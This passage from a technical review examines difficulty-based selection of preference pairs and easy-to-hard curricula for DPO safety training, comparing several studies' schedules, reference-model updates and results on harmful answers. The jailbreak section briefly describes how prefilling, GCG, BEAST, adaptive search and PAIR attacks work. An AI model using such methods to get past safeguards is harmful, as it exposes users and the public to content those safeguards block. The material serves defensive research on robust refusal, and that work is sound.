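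Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, avoided that work by using existing models. They usually used a preference-trained version of Llama 3, with its earlier checkpoint as the reference model. Scoring each pair took four forward passes, one for each response in each model, without generating any text. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, scoring, selection and training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs.

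Qi, Xu and Jin justify this choice by arguing that DPO gives more weight to pairs with small gaps, which makes their updates larger, so the model should learn more from them. The argument has two weaknesses. First, the weights depend on the model being trained and are equal for all pairs at the start, while the gaps come from a different model. Second, Qi, Xu and Jin also argue that pairs with gaps near zero are the most informative because the model is least certain about them, but they sort by signed value. This puts pairs with strongly negative gaps first, although the scoring model strongly favors the response labeled as worse in those pairs.

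### Six meanings of "hard"

Difficulty in safety data has several sources, and no score captures them all. The table shows how each source would affect the scores, based on their formulas.

| Source of difficulty | Example | Likely effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | A burglary lesson inside a novel | High harmful rate if the disguise works on this model |
| Severity | A request for help with a mass-casualty weapon | No score measures it, and if the model always refuses, the harmful rate is 0 |
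| Closeness to the boundary | "How do I break into publishing?" | Harmful rate of 0, even if the model always refuses |
| Length | A safe and an unsafe story of several pages | More extreme reward gaps in both directions, and the encoder reads only the beginning |
| Wrong label | An unsafe response marked as preferred | Often a negative reward gap and a high validation loss |
| A weakness of this model | A request in a language it knows poorly | Hard for this model and perhaps easy for another |

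Prompts about more severe harms can even have lower harmful rates. A model may refuse every request about weapons and answer a quarter of requests about petty vandalism, so a curriculum based on the rate would treat vandalism as harder. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their score counts failures but does not measure their severity. They suggest adding severity and the variety of harmful answers that a prompt produces.

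Harmless look-alikes are a larger gap, because the two safety scores measure only failures to refuse. To score a look-alike, a researcher would have to count how often the model wrongly refuses it. Gupta and colleagues came close to doing this when they prepared harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of its answers to them, but at least one of four attempts succeeded for 91% of the prompts. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, the figure would have been 99.9%. The refusals were therefore concentrated on a small group of prompts that the model refused almost every time. A curriculum could rank look-alikes by this measure, but Gupta and colleagues used it only to find an acceptable answer for each prompt. (Other researchers deliberately choose prompts near the safety boundary, as a later section describes.)

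Length affects the reward gap because the gap is a sum of differences over all the tokens. In the pairs that Qi, Xu and Jin selected from one dataset, the preferred responses averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the whole dataset. To test whether length explained their results, they trained reward models, which learn to score responses, on different 10% selections of the data. A reward model trained on the longest pairs ranked 73.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for a random selection and 75.9% for selection by reward gap. Length alone therefore helped a little but did not account for most of the gain. Gao and colleagues also found that hard pairs tended to be longer, but the lengths of easy and hard pairs overlapped so much that length was a poor substitute for validation loss.

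Difficulty seems to depend partly on the example and partly on the model. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that 3-billion-parameter models had ranked by difficulty. This helped, but somewhat less than using the larger model's own ranking. Qi, Xu and Jin scored examples with models from three families, and the resulting reward models had accuracies of 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0%. Much of what these scores measure therefore seems to be common to different models. That may not hold for jailbreaks, since a disguise that works on one model can fail on another that was trained against it.

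### Label noise that looks like difficulty

A pair with a wrong label is hard for a well-trained model, because the model has to prefer the worse response to get it right. Faulty pairs make up most of the two datasets that Kumar and colleagues filtered, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Their published counts imply the following breakdown:

| Preferred response / rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
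|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe / safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe / safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In most faulty pairs, both responses are safe or both are unsafe, so the pair doesn't teach the model when to refuse. Few pairs are reversed. Two similar refusals have a preference alignment margin near zero, and their reward gap may also be small. Either score can therefore make such a pair look like a subtle pair near the safety boundary. A curriculum that puts these pairs last would end with a stage that teaches little about safety, and a method that selects pairs with small gaps would tend to select them.

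A reversed pair, in which the label wrongly marks the compliant response as preferred, can count as easy. An abliterated model usually complies with a harmful request, so its answer resembles the preferred response and the margin is positive. An easy-first curriculum would then begin by training the model to comply. Validation loss has a similar weakness when an error is systematic, because models trained on half of the dataset learn the error and then have low loss on examples with the same error in the other half. Filtering the pairs for safety before scoring them, as Kumar and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

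Gao and colleagues argue that most of their hard pairs are not mislabeled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset, performance still fell. But reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would correct those and corrupt the other 70%. The test therefore rules out mislabeling of most hard pairs, but a substantial minority could still be mislabeled.

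Their examples suggest that such a minority exists, at least among the very hardest pairs. They printed the three pairs with the highest validation loss and judged two of them to be mislabeled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation to be added to a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response does that, while the preferred response adds a long, unrequested description of the coast. Pairs around the 60th percentile had correct labels and were hard because the tasks themselves were difficult, such as long arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino.

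### Should hard pairs be dropped or kept?

Gao and colleagues conclude that preference pairs beyond a model's capacity make it worse and should be left out, whereas Qi, Xu and Jin conclude that the hardest 10% to 15% of pairs are the most useful. Both groups mainly studied general helpfulness, and neither measured whether the model trained with DPO refuses harmful requests.

Gao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, with three seeds per condition. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. Performance fell when training reached the hard pairs. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from selecting easy pairs rather than ordering them. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur got the same result with mislabeled images. Gao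 and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the shuffled baseline and reused it for the other conditions, which if anything favored the baseline.

Two other explanations were tested. Mixing random pairs into every batch of the sorted data did not help, which makes forgetting an unlikely cause. Raising or lowering the learning rate did not help either.

Larger models could use more of the data. In ten runs for each of three Qwen 2.5 models, training on the easiest 64% of pairs worked best at 3 billion parameters, compared with 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that hard pairs exceed a model's capacity. The result fits less well with the idea that the hard pairs are simply mislabeled, unless larger models also tolerate wrong labels better.

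The final method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of the pairs and presents them from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the win rate over ordinary DPO from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. However, the figures for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may have contributed to the gains. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer answers, but the gains remained large after the win rate was corrected for length.

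Qi, Xu and Jin trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on the hardest 10% of each of four datasets. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%. It was also higher than with the full data on three of the datasets and nearly equal on the fourth. These differences are small, since the benchmark has only 805 prompts and a raw win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. They also report a single figure for each condition. On one dataset, a random 10% did better than the full data (19.6% against 18.1%), so part of the gain there came from training on less data.

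The two methods use nearly the same score. Validation loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta r})$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap, so it always falls as the gap rises. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of −2 gives 2.13. If one model computed both scores, the pairs with the highest losses would be those with the lowest gaps, and Gao and colleagues would discard the pairs that Qi, Xu and Jin would train on.

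The two methods score pairs with different models, so their rankings will not match exactly. Gao and colleagues use models trained on the same dataset, which learn its labeling patterns, while Qi, Xu and Jin use an outside model with its own preferences. If annotators consistently favored chatty answers, pairs labeled that way would be easy by the first method and could be hard by the second. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two rankings on the same pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin do show that many of the pairs they selected were not chosen by any competing method, including their version of Gao and colleagues' method. They describe that method as also using a reward model's uncertainty, but the original paper does not include this.

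That version did no better than random selection in length-controlled win rate on any of the four datasets. This was not a fair test of Gao and colleagues' claim, however, because every method in the comparison kept only 10% of the pairs. They recommend keeping about half and report that training on too few easy pairs gives poor results.

Both papers used UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, which allows a closer comparison. The win rates below are length-controlled.

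| | Gao and colleagues | Qi, Xu and Jin |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% |
| Model trained | Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 8B |
| Win rate with all pairs | 18.2% | 18.4% |
| Win rate with kept pairs | 24.9% | 18.4% |

On this dataset, dropping the hard pairs improved the model, while training on only the hardest tenth worked as well as training on all the pairs. These results are compatible because a model can learn most of what it would from the full dataset from a small set of hard pairs, and training on the easier half can still work better than training on everything.

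The results for different selection sizes also suggest that the very hardest pairs behave differently from other hard pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin trained reward models on different shares of a dataset of 385,000 pairs, always starting from the hardest. Accuracy was 62.8% with the hardest 5%, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all the data. A concentration of wrong labels among the hardest pairs would explain the poor result at 5%, and would fit the examples that Gao and colleagues printed. A lack of data is probably not the cause, since 5% is about 19,000 pairs and 7,700 were enough on another dataset. The accuracies at 10%, 15% and 100% are so close that they only weakly support the claimed optimum of 10% to 15%.

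The evidence closest to safety favors hard pairs. For each of the four datasets, reward models trained on the hardest 10% of pairs were 1.4 to 4.3 points more accurate on the safety portion of a benchmark than those trained on all the data. With Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, overall accuracy was 70.5% for the hardest 10%, 68.0% for a random 10% and 71.1% for the full dataset. But a reward model only has to pick the better of two responses, which is easier than producing a safe one.

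*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) estimates difficulty from the ratings already in a dataset, which takes no extra work. As a compromise, it keeps the hard pairs but trains on them with a supervised loss instead of DPO. The model then learns to write the preferred response without having to learn how it differs from a very similar rejected one. For safety data, the preferred response would still have to be safe.

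Dropping hard pairs also carries a particular risk in safety training. When Selective DPO left out the hardest half of the data, Mistral scored 14.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the model ignoring the required answer format and partly to many of the hard pairs involving mathematics. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. In a safety dataset, the hardest pairs could be the disguised harmful requests, and a model trained without them might improve on average while remaining easy to jailbreak.

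## How an easy-to-hard schedule is run

A difficulty score orders the training examples, but the developer still has to decide which ones the model can train on at each step. Kumar and colleagues compared four easy-to-hard schedules with ordinary shuffled DPO. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they sorted 7,371 training pairs by preference alignment margin. Every method used batches of 32 pairs and trained for the equivalent of five passes over the data, or about 1,150 updates.

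### A fixed list

The simplest schedule, which Kumar and colleagues call Sequential, sorts the pairs once and goes through them from easiest to hardest. The first batch contains the 32 easiest pairs, the second batch the next 32, and the 231st batch the hardest. As in shuffled training, the model trains on each pair five times and the reference model never changes. Sequential is the only schedule in the comparison that differs from shuffled training just in the order of the pairs.

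If all five passes use the same sorted list, the model returns to the easiest pairs after about 230 updates. The repetition should limit forgetting, but only the first pass builds up to the hardest pairs, because the model has already trained on them when the second begins.

### A growing pool

Another approach is to add harder examples while keeping the easy ones available, as Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum requires. *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues, 2019) defines "competence", $c(t)$, as the share of the ranked data available for training at step $t$. When $c(t) = 0.3$, each batch is drawn at random from the easiest 30% of examples. In the paper's experiments, competence depends only on the step number, not on how well the model is doing.

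The obvious choice is to raise $c$ at a constant rate. But as the pool grows, each example in it becomes less likely to appear in any given batch, so the model has less chance to learn from new examples before even harder ones arrive. Platanios and colleagues therefore make the pool grow more slowly as it gets larger, at a rate inversely proportional to its size:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{P}{c}$$

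Here $P$ is a constant. Integrating gives $c^2 = 2Pt + c_0^2$, where $c_0$ is the share of the data available at the start. If the pool has to reach 100% at step $T$, the result is the square-root schedule:

$$c(t) = \min\left(1, \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}\right)$$

Both Platanios and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues set $c_0$ to 0.01. With that value, the pool grows as follows:

| Share of the $T$ steps completed | Data available, square-root schedule | Data available, constant rate |
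|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 32% | 11% |
| 25% | 50% | 26% |
| 50% | 71% | 51% |
| 75% | 87% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The easier half of the data becomes available in the first quarter of the steps, and the harder half takes the other three quarters.

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on translation, ranking sentences by length or by the rarity of their words. It raised translation quality by up to 2.2 points on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, and cut training time by up to 70%. They also tried cube roots and higher roots, which add harder sentences to the training pool even faster at the start. The square root worked best, and with higher roots the results approached those of training without a curriculum.

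### How often the model sees each example

At each step, every example in the pool has the same chance of being selected. Easy examples are still selected much more often over a whole run, because they enter first, while the pool is still small.

The size of the effect follows from the schedule. Let $d$ be an example's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let $u = t/T$ be the share of the run completed. Since $c_0$ is tiny, $c$ is close to $\sqrt{u}$, and the example enters the pool when $\sqrt{u} = d$, or $u = d^2$. From then on, the pool holds $N\sqrt{u}$ of the $N$ examples, so a batch of $B$ includes this one with probability $B/(N\sqrt{u})$. Adding up these probabilities over the rest of the run gives the expected number of appearances:

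$$n(d) = \frac{BT}{N}\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = \frac{BT}{N}\cdot 2(1-d)$$

The factor $BT/N$ is the average number of appearances per example, so an example of rank $d$ appears $2(1-d)$ times as often as the average one. For a run equivalent to five passes, the numbers are:

| Difficulty rank $d$ | Frequency relative to average | Expected appearances | Chance of never appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
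| 0 (easiest) | 2.0 | 10 | below 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 90% |

The easiest half of the data fills 75% of the places in the batches, while the hardest tenth fills 1%. About 63% of the examples in that hardest tenth never appear at all. (These figures assume that each batch is a fresh uniform draw from the pool. Platanios and colleagues specify uniform sampling, while Kumar and colleagues' algorithm only specifies a sample from the pool.)

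If the pool grew at a constant rate, hard examples would be sampled even less often. The same calculation gives a relative frequency of about $\ln(1/d)$, which for the hardest examples is half of what the square root gives. Higher roots make the frequencies more equal, which may be part of why they brought Platanios and colleagues' results closer to those of ordinary training.

The imbalance was also less serious in the translation experiments because the curriculum covered only part of training. Platanios and colleagues set $T$ to the number of steps that ordinary training needed to reach about 90% of its final score. After step $T$ they trained on all the data, which gave the model time to learn the hardest sentences. Kumar and colleagues instead set $T$ to the full length of the run or, in a staged run, of the stage, so all the data was available only at the last update.

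A growing pool changes the selection of examples as well as their order, and the selection could help by itself. Gao and colleagues got better results from training on the easiest 50% or 60% of preference pairs, in random order, than from training on all of them. A growing pool also favors easy pairs, but less strongly.

A researcher could separate the two effects with a control that draws pairs with probabilities proportional to $2(1-d)$ throughout training. The model would then see each pair about as often as under the growing pool, but in no particular order. If the control worked as well as the growing pool, the order would not matter. None of the five methods that Kumar and colleagues compared is such a control.

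### Separate stages

Curri-DPO, the method that Pattnaik and colleagues introduced for general helpfulness, divides training into three stages. The model trains on a bucket of easy pairs, then on a medium bucket, then on a hard one, with random order inside each bucket. When a stage ends, the current model becomes the reference model for the next:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(k+1)} = \pi^{(k)}$$

The purpose is to let each stage concentrate on its own bucket instead of relearning what the model has already acquired.

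Kumar and colleagues adapted the method by sorting all their pairs by margin and cutting the list into three equal buckets. Each stage makes five passes over its bucket, so the model still sees every pair five times. The adaptation changes what the model can forget, because the easiest third of the pairs is not used in the last two thirds of training. In the original method, each prompt supplies one pair to every bucket, so all the prompts come back in the hard stage.

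2D-Curri-DPO, the method with a grid of difficulty levels, reduces this risk. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* describes adding a random sample of pairs from the previous cell to each new cell. The developer sets the sample size as a fraction of the new cell. At a fraction of 0.2, for example, a cell of 1,000 pairs would gain 200 earlier ones. Pairs from two or more cells back still drop out.

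### Staged-Competence, step by step

Kumar and colleagues' method, Staged-Competence, uses Curri-DPO's stages but replaces the random order inside each bucket with a growing pool. With the Llama 3 data, each bucket has 2,457 pairs and each stage lasts about 384 updates.

1. In the first stage, both the model and the reference model start as copies of the abliterated Llama 3. The algorithm ranks the easy bucket's pairs from 0 to 1 among themselves. At the first update, the pool holds about 128 pairs, or 5% of the bucket. It reaches half the bucket by update 96 and 71% by update 192, and the last pair becomes available at update 384.
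2. The trained model then becomes the new reference model. In the second stage, it trains on the medium bucket, again starting with a pool of about 128 pairs. The pairs from the easy bucket do not return.
3. The reference model changes once more, and the third stage repeats the procedure on the hard bucket. The model at the end of this stage is the final one.

Dividing the data into three buckets protects the hard pairs as a group, because each bucket gets a third of the updates regardless of difficulty. But the imbalance still occurs within each bucket. The shares below come from the same formula.

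| Share of all places in the batches | Shuffled, Sequential or Curri-DPO | One growing pool | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third of pairs | 33% | 56% | 33% |
| Middle third | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Hardest third | 33% | 11% | 33% |
| Hardest tenth | 10% | 1% | 3% |

The cuts between buckets can also give pairs of nearly equal difficulty very different amounts of training. The pair in position 2,457 is the hardest in the first bucket, so it becomes available only at the stage's final update, where it has about a 1.3% chance of being in the batch. The pair in position 2,458 may have almost the same margin, but because it is the easiest in the second bucket, the model trains on it nearly ten times.

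Kumar and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven stages on validation data, with one run for each setting, and chose three, which was the most stable across their models. Using seven stages instead of three both raises the number of new reference models from two to six and spreads the updates more evenly over the levels of difficulty.

Stages can also affect the learning rate. Kumar and colleagues list a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ but no schedule. If a developer runs each stage as a separate training job, with a rate that falls to zero and then starts again, the hard bucket gets a third of the summed learning rate, compared with the 11% calculated earlier for a single decline over the whole run. A staged method could then beat Sequential on hard prompts just because it made larger updates on the hard pairs.

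### What a new reference model does to the loss

The effect of changing the reference model is easier to see if the DPO loss is written in terms of preference gaps. Let $g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ be the model's gap between the safe and the unsafe response, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same gap for the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

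Only improvement over the reference model counts in training. *sDPO* (2024) introduced a method that also trains in steps, using each step's model as the reference for the next. It describes $g_{\text{ref}}$ as a lower bound that the model learns to exceed. With a fixed reference model, this bound stays at its starting level. Replacing the reference after a step raises the bound to the level the model has just reached, if that step improved the model.

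In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight in the gradient fell to about 0.05 once its gap had grown by 30. If a second stage added another 30 with the same reference model, the weight would fall to about 0.0025, and a third stage could widen the gap only slightly. Replacing the reference model after each stage restores the weight, so the gap can keep growing.

The penalty for drifting starts again in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective that rewards preferred responses and penalizes distance from the reference model. In its exact solution, the ideal model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply. If the solution of one stage becomes the reference model for the next, and the reward stays the same, the exponents add up:

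$$\pi^{(3)} \propto \pi^{(0)}\, e^{3r/\beta}$$

In this idealized case, replacing the reference model twice gives the same model as a single run with a third of the original $\beta$, or about 0.033 instead of 0.1. Real stages use different pairs and stop before reaching the ideal solution, so the equivalence is only a rough guide.

Kumar and colleagues tracked the average gap on held-out pairs during training. With Staged-Competence, the gap rose sharply at the start of each new stage and ended at roughly 2.5 times the level of shuffled DPO. They left the reference model out of this measurement, so the jumps reflect changes in the trained model itself. The jumps do not show that difficulty caused them, because a new reference model would restore the weight of every pair even if the next bucket were no harder. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless take them as confirmation that each new level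 of difficulty provides a fresh training signal.

Developers can also update the reference model without using a curriculum. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes doing so at fixed intervals during training, either by copying the current model or by gradually blending its parameters into the reference model. The motivation is that the DPO loss flattens as the model moves away from a fixed reference. The paper acknowledges that this method relaxes the original limit on how far the model can move from its starting point.

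*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) seems to disagree, since it describes the same kind of update as a way to prevent excessive divergence. The two descriptions refer to distance from different models. The model stays close to its latest reference model, but that reference model changes, so the distance from the original model can keep growing. For example, 2D-Curri-DPO replaces the reference model whenever the estimated KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ, passes a threshold. This limits how far the model moves from each reference model, but not how many times the reference model is replaced.

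A model can degenerate if its reference model drifts too far from the original. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers trained an image generator and replaced its reference model every 32 updates. The reference model gradually lost its ability to produce good images and stopped constraining the trained model, which then degenerated too. To prevent this, the researchers limited how far the reference model could move from the original. Kumar and colleagues' method is much more cautious, using three reference models in a run that would go through about 36 at that rate. Even so, in one set of Staged-Competence runs they cut training on Yi-1.5-9B from five passes per stage to four, because the fifth slightly lowered the quality of its answers.

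Mistakes can also carry over between stages. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if faulty preferences distort the model in one round, the distorted model becomes the reference for the next, and the errors can grow. In unfiltered safety data, the reversed pairs that count as easy for an abliterated model would be in the first bucket, so they would affect every later reference model.

Each reference model depends on which pairs came earlier, so order and replacement can interact. But replacing the reference model would restore the weights and loosen the limit on drift with any order. A researcher could measure this effect separately by dividing the pairs into three random buckets, training on them in turn and replacing the reference model at the same two points. A shuffled run with a fixed reference model and a lower $\beta$ would be an easier check to run. If either one matched Curri-DPO, sorting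 the buckets by difficulty would have added nothing.

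## Easy-to-hard against random order in safety training

Kumar and colleagues ran the main direct test of easy-to-hard order in safety training, in a paper posted in May 2026 and revised in November. They trained three models on the same preference pairs in five ways: shuffled DPO, a fixed easy-to-hard list, a growing pool, Curri-DPO's separate stages, and Staged-Competence, which combines stages with growing pools. Staged-Competence more than halved the rate of harmful answers compared with shuffled DPO. The fixed list, which changes only the order, achieved less than a third of that reduction.

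The first version of the study trained each model once per method. Its abstract reported reductions of 16% in harmful answers and 20% in successful attacks (both in percentage points). The ICML 2026 listing for Kumar and colleagues still gives these figures. The revision repeated the main comparison with three random seeds and found reductions of 13.6 and 16.5 points. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

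### Models, data and tests

The experiment started from abliterated versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi-1.5 9B. These models refuse almost nothing, so any refusals after training had to come from DPO.

Kumar and colleagues filtered PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF by discarding pairs in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the preferred response unsafe or the rejected one safe. This removed 88% of the pairs, and the training pairs came from the remaining 10,931.

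The researchers named the cleaned dataset PiKacHHU. They set aside 2,185 pairs for testing and 1,093 for validation, and removed training pairs whose prompts also appeared in either set, which left about 7,400 pairs for training.

Every run used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. All methods used the same learning rate, batch size and DPO constant $\beta$.

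Three benchmarks of plain harmful requests (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI) served as out-of-distribution tests. To check that they differed from the training data, Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Given one training prompt and one benchmark prompt, it correctly told which was which 96% to 99.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for prompts from two random halves of the training data. Some of this difference may be stylistic, since among the prompts printed in the paper, those from AdvBench are commands and those from the training data are questions.

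### Harmful answers under each schedule

The table averages results over the three models and three seeds. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the safe response.

| Method | Harmful response rate | Reduction in points | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled DPO | 23.5% | | 86.2% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard list | 19.3% | 4.2 | 86.3% |
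| Curri-DPO | 19.1% | 4.4 | 88.1% |
| Growing pool | 13.9% | 9.6 | 86.2% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% | 13.6 | 88.0% |

The fixed list's 4.2-point reduction is the best available estimate of the effect of order alone, and is 31% of the gain from Staged-Competence.

A growing pool more than doubled that reduction without changing the reference model, but it also shows the model easy pairs far more often than hard ones. The additional 5.4 points could come from this imbalance or from keeping easy pairs available as harder ones are added.

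Apart from the fixed list, the methods cover every combination of shuffling or a growing pool with one stage or three stages with new reference models. Replacing shuffling with a growing pool lowered the harmful response rate by 9.6 points in a single stage and by 9.2 points in three. Dividing training into three stages lowered it by 4.4 points with shuffling and by 4.0 with a growing pool. The two changes therefore worked almost independently, and the growing pool accounted for about 70% of the combined reduction.

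Reward accuracy followed a different pattern, rising by about two points in the two methods with new reference models and staying level in the others. The growing pool greatly reduced harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts but ranked familiar pairs no better than shuffled DPO did. A developer who chose a schedule by its accuracy on held-out pairs would therefore have chosen Curri-DPO instead.

Staged-Competence came first in both versions, but the ranking of the simpler schedules is uncertain because it changed between them. In the first version, with one run per model, the harmful response rate averaged 21.8% for shuffled DPO, 13.7% for the fixed list, 14.9% for Curri-DPO, 17.1% for the growing pool and 5.7% for Staged-Competence. Order alone therefore achieved half of Staged-Competence's gain over shuffled DPO, and the growing pool was the weakest curriculum, whereas it was second best in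 the revision. The revision also used a slightly smaller training set, but chance is the more likely reason for the change. The revision's figures are better estimates because they average three runs. Even so, Sweeney's formula implies that three runs per method can reliably detect only differences larger than about 2.3 times the standard deviation between shuffles.

### How far to trust the judge

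GPT-4o-mini filtered the training data and also judged the models' answers. To test its judgments, two of the researchers labeled 200 answers, half of which it had classified as safe and half as unsafe, without seeing its labels. It agreed with the human labels on 93% of the answers, more often than the three other judges tested. Of its 14 errors, 13 were unsafe answers that it had classified as safe.

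Kumar and colleagues conclude that the reported rates are slightly too low and that the true gap between the methods is, if anything, larger. That follows if the judge misses the same share of unsafe answers for every model. But in the sample, 13 of the 100 answers the judge labeled safe were unsafe. If that share applied to the full results, the harmful response rate would be about 33% for shuffled DPO and 22% for Staged-Competence. The gap would shrink to about 12 points, and Staged-Competence would leave more than twice as many harmful answers as reported.

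The error for Staged-Competence is probably smaller than that, because the sample included answers from the abliterated models, and a partly harmful answer is harder to judge than a plain refusal. The improvement holds under either assumption, but the low absolute rates are less certain.

### Resistance to attacks

Five jailbreak methods tested the models further:

- Prefilling starts the model's answer with the first 20 tokens of a harmful one, so that the model has to continue from there.
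- GCG adds an optimized string of tokens to the request. The researchers computed these strings on the ordinary, safety-trained version of each model and reused them on the DPO-trained versions.
- BEAST and an adaptive random search also add strings, but optimize them against each model under test.
- PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal.

On average, the attack success rate fell from 37.4% with shuffled DPO to 20.9% with Staged-Competence. The averages over the five attacks for each model were as follows:

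| Model | Shuffled DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 30.8% | 8.8% |

Staged-Competence had the lower rate in all 15 combinations of model and attack. For GCG, the differences were much larger than the variation between training runs. On Llama, for instance, the rate fell from 23.6% (standard deviation 1.6) to 10.4% (2.3). With PAIR on the same model, the two methods' rates were within one standard deviation of each other.

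The evidence is weaker for BEAST, PAIR and the adaptive search, which used only 40 harmful requests each, compared with about 400 for the other two attacks. A single request changes the result of a run by 2.5 percentage points. The 40 requests may also be atypical, and training with three seeds does not remove that uncertainty. In the PAIR test, the attacking model is the abliterated Qwen3 8B from which Kumar and colleagues trained the Qwen target, although they describe the attacker as coming from a different family than the targets.

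The first version gives some indication of how the simpler schedules handle attacks, based on one run per model. The average attack success rate across prefilling and GCG was 31.2% for shuffled DPO, 25.6% for the fixed list, 25.3% for the growing pool, 22.7% for Curri-DPO and 11.3% for Staged-Competence. Ordering alone, as in the fixed list, achieved 28% of the reduction from shuffled DPO to Staged-Competence. Ordering made almost no difference on Qwen, where prefilling succeeded slightly more often with the fixed list than with shuffling.

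### Suppression beyond the first tokens

To find out whether the curriculum made refusal less shallow, Kumar and colleagues compared each trained model with its abliterated starting point. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$ of an unsafe response, they define suppression as

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the unsafe tokens that come before it. A positive value means that training has made the model less likely to continue the unsafe response at that point. A value of 2.3, for example, means that the token has become ten times less likely. The researchers averaged this measure over 200 rejected responses from the test set, up to the 128th token.

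In the first version's runs, Staged-Competence suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly than shuffled DPO at almost every position. Its total suppression over the response was about three times that of shuffled DPO in all three models. This fits the prefilling results, since a model that suppresses unsafe tokens in the middle of a response is more likely to recover from a harmful opening.

The result is better evidence for stronger suppression than for deeper suppression. Qi and colleagues define alignment as shallow when its effect is concentrated in the first tokens. If the curve for Staged-Competence is about three times as high at every position, the first tokens still account for the same share of the effect. Such a model is harder to jailbreak, but its training has produced a larger change of the same kind.

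Replacing the reference model could produce that result regardless of the order of the pairs. In the idealized calculation from the previous section, replacing it twice moves the gap between safe and unsafe responses three times as far from its starting level. The measured suppression was about three times that of shuffled DPO, and the final log-probability gap was roughly 2.5 times that of shuffled DPO in the revision and 3 times in the first version. The match may be a coincidence, since real training stages stop well short of the ideal solution.

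Curri-DPO replaces the reference model as often as Staged-Competence does, yet its harmful response rate was almost twice as high, which is a reason to doubt that new reference models explain the whole difference. Token-by-token measurements for Curri-DPO and the fixed list would help separate the causes, but the published curves cover only shuffled DPO and Staged-Competence.

The prefilling results weakly suggest that order can contribute. In the first version, the fixed list lowered the success rate of prefilling from 46.5% to 31.0% on Llama and from 26.5% to 19.2% on Yi, with the reference model unchanged. On Qwen, the rate rose from 51.7% to 52.8%. Two improvements in three single runs are weak evidence, but they are more than one would expect from the gradient argument for shallow alignment.

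### Kinds of harm that are rare in the training data

A model may learn to refuse the harms it saw often in training and still help with others. To examine this, Kumar and colleagues sorted the training and test prompts into twelve categories. Several categories were much rarer in training than in the tests. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. The table gives harmful response rates for some of the categories, pooled over the three models.

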